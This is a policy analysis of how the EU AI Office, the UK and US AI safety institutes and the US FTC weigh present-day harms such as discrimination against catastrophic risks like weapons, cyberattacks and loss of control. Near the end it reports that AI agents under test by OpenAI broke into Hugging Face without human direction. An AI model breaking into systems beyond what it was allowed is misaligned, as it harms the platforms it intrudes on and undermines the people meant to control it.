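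The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for systems in regulated products to August 2028. It did so because technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and companies complained about costs. Someone worried about present-day harms could still point out that the rules for frontier models took effect on time and that frontier incidents have dominated the Office's public enforcement. But work on everyday harms has continued. In November the Office published a draft template to help employers, public bodies and others assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights, and the same Omnibus added the nudification ban.

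The incidents changed what politicians talked about. In her September address to Parliament, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised talks with AI developers about the pace of development. The AI Office did not visibly reassign staff in response, perhaps because it had few people to spare.

Asked in September about calls to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission's critics mostly accept that the powers exist but doubt that the Office can use them. Benifei wants the Commission to give the Office more political backing, money and expertise. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself,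 because the most demanding duties rely on what companies report about their own models. These groups work mainly on risks from advanced AI, so they say less about whether the Office neglects discrimination.

Roughly half of the Office's staff work outside its two regulatory units. If the four other units do mostly what their names suggest, more of the staff work on promoting AI than on either safety mission. The EU might never have funded those posts for another purpose, so promotion did not necessarily take posts from regulation. But if the Commission needs 15 people quickly for the new work on chatbots, it could move them from the four other units without weakening its supervision of frontier models.

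From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will require the Office to supervise any hiring or education tools that frontier developers build on their own models, and to receive reports of serious incidents involving those tools. If the Office has not filled the new posts by then, its managers will have to choose between assigning staff to those cases and assigning them to the underlying models.

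## How the EU code of practice ranked the two kinds of risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already puts some risks ahead of others, so the AI Office's managers will not make that choice from scratch. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for model developers. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk, and it applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

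A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company adheres to the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

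For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold back the model or reduce the risk, which can delay a release. Risks that don't count as systemic may get no formal assessment.

The list also affects what the Office can easily check. Its staff can see at once whether a company has tested for a risk the code names, but if a company leaves out some other risk, they first have to argue that it was systemic. Researchers also use the code as a standard for comparison. For example, *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares existing AI benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies the code lists.

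### From six compulsory risks to four

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six compulsory risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, such as threats to privacy. A month later, the second draft introduced a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and critical infrastructure.

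The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, had only four compulsory risks. The drafters had merged automated AI research into loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, dates discrimination's removal from the compulsory list to the third draft. So do Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, and two of them took part in the drafting process. Some other accounts date the removal to the second draft.

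The lower list included present-day harms, such as threats to privacy and free expression and sexual images of children, but also major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, which could be catastrophic. Companies had to assess the risks on this list only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, objected in a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that assessing threats to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" and that this "was never the intention". *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil-society organisations published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also objected to the downgrading of risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

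The final text kept the same four compulsory risks but strengthened the duty to consider the others.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Companies may add it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Additional risk for consideration |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For potential consideration | For potential consideration |
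| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must consider it, and assess it fully if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

The complaint that rights had suddenly become voluntary was therefore accurate for discrimination but not for privacy, because considering privacy had never been compulsory. The final text gives companies a firmer duty to consider it than the first draft did.

### What every signatory must assess

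The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the final text, gives the exact wording of the four risks. In the first, a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging. In the second, loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the third, a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks.

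The fourth, harmful manipulation, covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Of the compulsory risks, it is the closest to present-day harms. The third draft mentioned large-scale fraud, but the final wording does not. Voice-cloning fraud would probably still qualify if a model could deceive millions of pensioners, but probably not if a gang used the model to rob a few hundred families.

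For everything else, including discrimination, companies must start by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". They must base the list on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code also gives examples that companies "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Companies then analyse the listed risks and identify which are systemic.

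Suppose a developer finds that its model gives lower scores to job applicants with African names. The developer must put discrimination on its list of possible systemic risks. Hundreds of hiring tools may run on the model, so the effect on the market could be large and spread widely. But the code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the developer could argue that much older models do the same thing and take discrimination off the list. It could not take cyberattacks off, because it has to assess them in any case.

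Even if the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it can use a looser standard than for the four compulsory risks. For those four, developers must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. For other risks, they can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

The final duty is thus not quite optional, although it nearly was in March 2025. A signatory must consider whether its model threatens people's rights on a large scale, but it makes the first judgment itself. It must keep a record of its key decisions, and the Office can ask to see that record.

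Benifei accepted the result. He and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the European Parliament's working group on the Act, said the code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights (CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*). *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) is more critical. It calls the final text a compromise and notes that the four compulsory risks barely touch on fundamental rights, except for a limited mention under manipulation.

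### Testing the arguments against the AI Act

The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

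The negotiators argued in their letter that the drafters had confused two questions. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether its developer has extra duties, and a developer with those duties must assess all large-scale risks, including risks to rights. The first part of the definition is a problem for this argument because it sets a condition on the risk as well as the model. The negotiators quoted the words about fundamental rights but left out that condition.

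The negotiators have a better argument in recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that gives "harmful bias and discrimination" as an example of systemic risk. A recital cannot override the definition, but this one shows that the legislators thought discrimination could meet it. The final code requires companies to check whether discrimination meets the definition, which is easier to defend than listing it for "potential consideration", as the third draft did.

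Much then depends on what "specific" means. If it covers only harms that nobody could cause without a frontier model, discrimination does not qualify, since simple software has discriminated for years. Manipulation might not qualify either, because fraudsters managed without AI. If it also covers harms that advanced capabilities make much worse, some discrimination could qualify. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English than smaller ones, even though they processed the dialect better. This is one result about older models, and the trend may not have continued, but evidence of this kind would make discrimination a systemic risk under the broader reading.

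The experts who led work on the safety chapter wanted the narrower reading, and in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked the Commission to say that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and feared that the Act's threshold for computing power would soon cover hundreds of models. That is a good reason to limit the number of companies, but a strict frontier test could exclude a risk once it became widespread. If dozens of ordinary models could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger would no longer be specific to the frontier, even though more people could cause it.

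In the third draft, the drafters made measurable danger levels optional for risks outside the four compulsory ones, because such levels might not suit them. They also noted that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage. However, the Act's definition does not require a risk to be measurable, and some bias is easier to measure than loss of control. For example, an evaluator can send a model thousands of CVs that are identical except for the name and compare the scores. The drafters had a stronger argument when they treated bias as a tendency rather than an ability, since a scale of capabilities does not fit a tendency well. That justifies using a different kind of test for discrimination, which the final text allows, but it does not justify leaving discrimination untested.

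The drafters also argued that other laws deal better with the serious risks they had taken off the compulsory list. They named the AI Act's rules on systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology platforms. But the definition of systemic risk does not exclude harms that other laws cover, and other laws also forbid cyberattacks and biological weapons. The argument is stronger on practical grounds, because the maker of a hiring tool can test how it ranks applicants for real jobs, whereas the developer of the underlying model cannot foresee every use.

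CDT went through the other laws and found gaps:

- The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to certain uses, so a product outside those categories may escape them even if it runs on a frontier model.
- Makers of high-risk systems have to manage only risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from somebody else's model, they may be unable to fix it.
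- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require assessments of fundamental rights.
- Regulators were still working out how the GDPR applies to AI models.

The second gap matters most for discrimination. Under the third draft, developers had to document how they looked for identifiable biases in training data but did not have to share that information with companies that built on their models. A small firm could therefore be responsible for a biased hiring tool without knowing much about where the bias came from.

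### What companies assess in practice

The leading developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Anthropic's December 2025 framework for California's frontier AI law covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. None of the three sets a level of discrimination at which the company would hold back a model.

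The companies do test for bias. In 2025, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 both included results from a standard test of social stereotypes. But these tests are not part of the frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

This does not show that the code made companies neglect discrimination, because OpenAI and Anthropic adopted frameworks for catastrophic risks in 2023, before work on the code began. The drafters may have been following the companies. The code's clearest effect may be on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, and three months later the code required signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

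Signatories must give the Office their full frameworks, but they publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company considered discrimination carefully before rejecting it or hardly considered it. A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that readers can easily treat the chapter as a guide to catastrophic risk. METR based it mainly on the code and wrote it for a hypothetical developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks".

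### Crowding out or a division of labour?

In *EU AI Act*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face warned that the first draft, in which covering discrimination was still compulsory, devoted so much effort to the listed risks that better-documented ones could be left short of resources. It also warned against handling such risks only at the level of the model, without regard to context. This second warning favours a division of labour in which model developers deal with some dangers and the makers and users of particular systems deal with others.

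The drafting history fits a division of labour better than crowding out, since there is no sign that discrimination lost its place because the Office needed its staff for catastrophic risks. Pressure to regulate less is a likelier cause. Benifei told Meyer that he thought pressure was coming from the United States, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a drafting workshop talked about easing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The four remaining risks may also have been the easiest to keep, because the leading developers already tested for most of them.

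The code could still cause work on catastrophic risks to crowd out work on present-day harms later. Results are normally harder to show for catastrophic risks, but the code names four compulsory ones, with tests and danger levels that the Office's staff can check. To act on discrimination, staff would have to challenge a company's judgement about which risks are specific to frontier models. A manager who wants clear results from supervising models would find the compulsory risks more rewarding.

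A division of labour also works only if both sets of rules are in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists hiring, education and credit scoring, where much algorithmic discrimination happens, among the high-risk uses. The rules for these uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission could begin fining model developers. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for regulated products. For at least 16 months, the Office can punish a developer that ignores the risk of cyberattacks, but nobody can enforce the AI Act's main rules against a biased hiring tool.

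The drafters pointed to those rules in March 2025, eight months before the Commission proposed the delay. Their argument was reasonable at the time, but it is much weaker until the rules apply in December 2027. Existing equality and data-protection law still applies, as do the eight bans in the Act that took effect in February 2025. The ban on "nudification" apps followed only in December 2026, moving sexual images from the third draft's lower list to an outright ban. Applicants whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly have gained no similar protection.

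While the EU institutions were negotiating the Omnibus, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* also objected that the positions of all three would make it harder for bodies that protect fundamental rights to demand documents directly from companies. These bodies would be among the first to need evidence of discrimination during the delay.

The Office must review the code at least every two years, so it could reconsider the compulsory list in summer 2027, before the high-risk rules apply. It can also act sooner, because signatories must consider relevant information from the Office when they list possible systemic risks. If the Office published evidence that frontier models discriminate in new or more damaging ways, every signatory would have to consider it, even if the code stayed the same.

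## How the UK and US safety institutes narrowed their scope

The UK and US governments set up their safety institutes in November 2023 without passing laws, so one cabinet member in each country was able to change the institute's purpose in 2025. The AI Office's duties are set out in the AI Act, so its managers can neglect discrimination but cannot remove it from those duties.

### What the UK institute was meant to cover

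Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four areas for early tests. The institute would measure how much AI helps people who want to cause harm, for example with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It would also check how easily an attacker could bypass a model's safeguards, and look for abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. The fourth area, societal impacts, covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation,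 damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The department expected to do some of this testing after release, using incident reports and data on how people use AI. The paper also allowed the institute to examine narrow systems with a high potential for harm, so a biased hospital algorithm could have been within its scope.

The institute was "not a regulator" and had no say over whether a company released a model. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. The department promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

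### What the early staff worked on

Three months later the institute had 23 technical researchers, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by its chair (Hogarth, 2024). One of its three research directors, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, had joined to lead the work on societal impacts. The institute had also announced Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director the previous October, but she was not staying. Hogarth explained that she wanted to continue her other projects.

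Hogarth's list of tests was narrower than the founding paper's. The institute would concentrate on chemical, biological and cyber dangers in its misuse tests, and would study how talking to AI affects people and what they use it for in its tests of societal impacts. Hogarth did not mention bias. The institute mainly measured its performance by its staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 since November. This total excluded experience in other fields, such as discrimination law.

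The institute did some work on bias. In one early test, its researchers found that a language model recommended different careers depending on how well off the user's parents were. The institute also invited grant applications on subjects such as AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Bias was therefore a small part of the institute's work, although ministers had put it first when they described the range of risks.

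### The renaming in February 2025

A Labour government took over in July 2024. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a law that would make the institute more independent of his department. On 14 February 2025, with no such law in place, he told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

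| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | On the list of early tests | Not a focus |
| Privacy | On the list | Not mentioned |
| Psychological effects and manipulation | On the list | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not on the list, though cybercrime was | Named as priorities |
| Chemical, biological and cyber attacks | On the list | Named as priorities |
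| Loss of control | On the list | A risk the country "cannot afford to ignore" |

Kyle kept catastrophic risks in the institute's scope, along with present-day harms that almost everyone agrees are crimes, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He created a team to study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry for policing. He dropped bias, whose definition people dispute. He made this distinction himself in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, when he said that the staff's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

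Some early reports overstated the change. Meyer thought the institute had also stopped focusing on loss of control, but Kyle's letter contradicts this. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer work on disinformation, but the government's phrase was "freedom of speech", and the institute later published research on political persuasion.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit, and said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to deal with it. He also warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and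 the UK. These scandals do not show that a frontier-model laboratory was the right place for work on bias. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Auditors of government software would have been more likely to find that fault than people who test chatbots.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group often critical of AI companies, raised an objection that did not concern bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine military uses of frontier AI, but feared that systems that were not ready would pass superficial checks "under the banner of security". She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic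 to explore using its models in public services.

The timing led some observers to suspect that the UK was following the US. In the same week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Meyer saw a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) also concludes that Britain was aligning itself with US priorities. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the timing. The government gave its own reasons for not signing, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance.

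### Who deals with bias in Britain now

Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and fair to adopt. The challenge was a grant competition that the government launched in 2023, offering up to £400,000, or 0.4% of the institute's initial £100 million. Neither programme gives rejected job applicants a way to complain.

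The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data-protection regulator kept their powers, so Kyle's announcement did not take away anyone's legal rights. But these bodies have far less access to unreleased models than the institute does. The institute would have been the public body best placed to discover that a new model was biased against some job applicants before hundreds of hiring tools used it.

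### What the institute has published since

Summerfield's area did better than the letter suggested. In 2025 he and colleagues at the institute and several universities published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to 19 language models about political issues. The models changed people's opinions, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

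The institute continued to research a present-day harm, emotional reliance on AI, under its new name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that a third of the British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and about one in 25 did so every day. The researchers also read posts in an online forum for users of AI companions, where people described something like withdrawal symptoms when the service went down.

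The institute has much less public work on fraud and child sexual abuse, although Kyle had named both as priorities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the institute's main subjects as cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation. The criminal misuse team may have done work that isn't public, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The law also hindered work on abuse images. Creating such an image is a crime in Britain even if the purpose is to test a model, and the government did not propose an exception for authorised testers until November 2025.

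By May 2026 the UK institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Companies still don't tell the institute how they train their models.

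The work that the UK institute kept after its renaming did well. The institute has become a model for other governments, and no prominent British politician has tried to close it.

### How the US institute lost "safety" and "fairness"

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" in NIST's announcement of the agreements. The institute's consortium of outside partners grew from about 200 companies, universities and other organisations to about 280.

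Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had covered civil rights as well as dangerous capabilities. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The US institute's staff were not invited to the summit. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees. The dismissals extended throughout the government, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new, so the threat to their jobs was not necessarily a judgement on their work. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing weeks earlier.

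In March NIST sent the consortium's members a new agreement. The old one had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reports that NIST removed all three terms and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST also removed work on tools to label AI-generated content and trace its origin, which could have helped against deepfakes and some kinds of fraud.

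On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and compare American AI with that of rival countries.

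The center also gained something close to a promotional mandate. Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", and its tasks include defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its list of "demonstrable" risks includes neither discrimination nor loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for both, but "demonstrable" is a difficult standard for loss of control because, as the International AI Safety Report warned, the proof may come too late.

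In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't account for the deletion of fairness from the partner agreements three months earlier.

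Some work on bias survived elsewhere in the agency. When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026, it dropped "Safety" from the name but set up six task groups, including one on the "bias and limitations of generative tools", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Given the wording of the 2025 agreement, "bias" could mean discrimination, political slant or both. NIST has not published records of what the consortium does, so outsiders cannot easily tell which.

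### The US center in 2026

The center had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, which suggests the center employs about 30 people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at about an eighth of the British one, but counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply that the British institute has a budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

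IFP estimated that doing all the tasks the administration had given the center would cost $84 million a year. A minimal version, with basic tests and little international work, would cost $26 million. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. None of the four groups of tasks in the estimate deals with discrimination, so even the $84 million budget would include no work on it.

In 2026 the center's staff evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency test AI before buying it, according to NIST. They also started work on NIST's standards for AI agents. Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, remained head of AI safety after "safety" was removed from the center's name.

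But the administration repeatedly weakened the center. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months and that the director of NIST became acting head. The center had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the government imposed export controls on them, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

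Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes an assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the order may have had exceptions or taken effect late in the month. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

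The page's title comes from a second renaming. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes how Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This renaming changed little except the name, and the center's tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025.

The reporting lines changed more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber directors. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the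 president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an evaluator can gain access to powerful officials while losing the freedom to share its findings with anyone else.

### Two institutes that kept a wider scope

Other governments still fund both missions in one institute. *AI Safety Institute Landscape* puts Singapore's budget at S$10 million a year and Canada's at C$50 million over five years, each less than US$10 million a year. The briefing is unsigned, so it is a weak source for exact figures.

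AI Verify, the Singapore government's framework for testing AI, has 11 principles, including fairness. In February 2025, the same month Britain renamed its institute, Singapore's government published the results of an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce cultural stereotypes. Its partner in the exercise was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that Chowdhury had co-founded. Canada's institute funds research on AI in the legal system and on linguistic equality, meaning how well AI serves speakers of different languages and dialects.

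The Singaporean and Canadian institutes work on fairness with about as much money as Congress appropriated for the US center, so a small budget does not force an institute to drop the subject. But neither has been through a change of governing party, as the British and American institutes have. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since before independence, and in Canada the party that founded the institute won the next election.

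### Were the institutes always about security?

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the staff "have always focussed on", and Hogarth said the institute had focused on security "from the start". If they were right, the renaming removed almost nothing from the institute's work.

The British institute's tests and staffing suggest that its focus was already narrow before it was renamed. By February 2024, a year before the renaming, Hogarth's list of tests did not mention bias, and the institute measured its strength by its staff's years of frontier AI experience. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti's statement for the Center for Data Innovation, also described the change as "doubling down" on an existing focus on narrow risks. The Center is a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. Bhatti had no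 reason to flatter the minister, since she thought that focus was a mistake and wanted an institute that promoted good uses of AI.

The founding paper contradicts them. It defined AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them or steal information. Under these definitions, testing whether a chatbot helps someone make anthrax was safety work. Kyle used "security" to cover most of what the paper had called safety, but not bias, so the word's meaning had changed along with the institute's name.

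Both accounts are partly right about Britain. Bias was firmly established in the institute's documents, but it received little attention in its research. Hiring decisions in 2023 and 2024 had already caused most of the narrowing, much as models of crowding out predict for a mission that staff find less familiar and harder to measure. Kyle's announcement in February 2025 ruled out reversing it. Until then, a member of Parliament could ask why the institute was not doing the testing for systemic discrimination set out in its founding paper. After the announcement, the government could answer that this work was no longer part of the institute's remit.

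The explanation that the institutes were always about security is weaker for the US. NIST had included fairness, safety and the labelling of synthetic content in its agreements with partners and later removed them. Lutnick also presented the new center as a break with "censorship and regulations".

### Losing a mission by announcement

Kyle made the UK change through a speech, a statement and a letter, and Lutnick made the US change through a press release, so neither needed a vote. Because no law had ever required the bias tests, nobody could sue to bring them back, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff could ask a judge to restore work that Congress had required. No law required the US center's catastrophic-risk work either, and the administration removed the center's director and halted its reports just as easily. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to put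 the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

This differs from ordinary crowding out because a mission that the governing party dislikes can lose the agency credit. In the example with 100 staff, both missions earned it some. Suppose the agency has 50 people on each mission and a new government cuts its staff by 40% because it objects to the work on discrimination. If the cuts fall evenly, catastrophic-risk work loses 20 people even though no politician objected to it. A director who expects such a cut has a reason to close the discrimination team first and hope to keep the 50 people on catastrophic risk.

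The British institute's history fits that reasoning, since it prospered after it stopped working on bias. The unanimous committee vote in Washington also came after fairness was no longer part of the American institute's work, and it is hard to imagine the same vote for a center that tested hiring tools for racial bias. But neither case proves that work on bias had endangered work on catastrophic risks. Vance attacked caution about AI in general, and he would probably have disliked an institute that dealt only with catastrophes. British ministers of both parties had supported their institute while its remit still included bias.

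Dropping fairness from its scope did not protect the US center for long. Its worst year came after the renaming, when its official tasks all concerned security and competition. The disputes were over Anthropic and over who in Washington should control decisions about frontier models.

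## How the United States divides the work

The center in Washington that tests frontier models cannot order a company to change one, and Congress has put no other agency in charge of AI. When an AI product hurts people, or seems as if it might, officials use the general laws they already enforce. In the autumn of 2026, consumer-protection lawyers, who usually deal with scams and misleading advertising, were investigating whether companies could control their most advanced models.

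The main reason was that in July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face with no human directing them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and protects consumers in most industries. Its main consumer law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention AI. A company deceives its customers if it makes a misleading claim that would affect a reasonable person's choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

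The commission had already used this law against present-day harms. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers, especially women and people of colour, as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who treat chatbots as companions.

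The FTC's investigation of frontier incidents became public on 30 September 2026, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said that each ran to more than 50 pages, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

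The interest in marketing suggests that FTC lawyers might build a case by comparing what a company told its customers about safety with what its engineers wrote to each other. They would need to prove that the company had misled people about a model's dangers, not that the model was dangerous. They have done that kind of work for decades.

The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Most of its cases end in a consent order, often lasting 20 years, and large fines come only if the company later violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. A first order against an AI developer might therefore matter mostly because it would let the commission fine the developer for a later violation.

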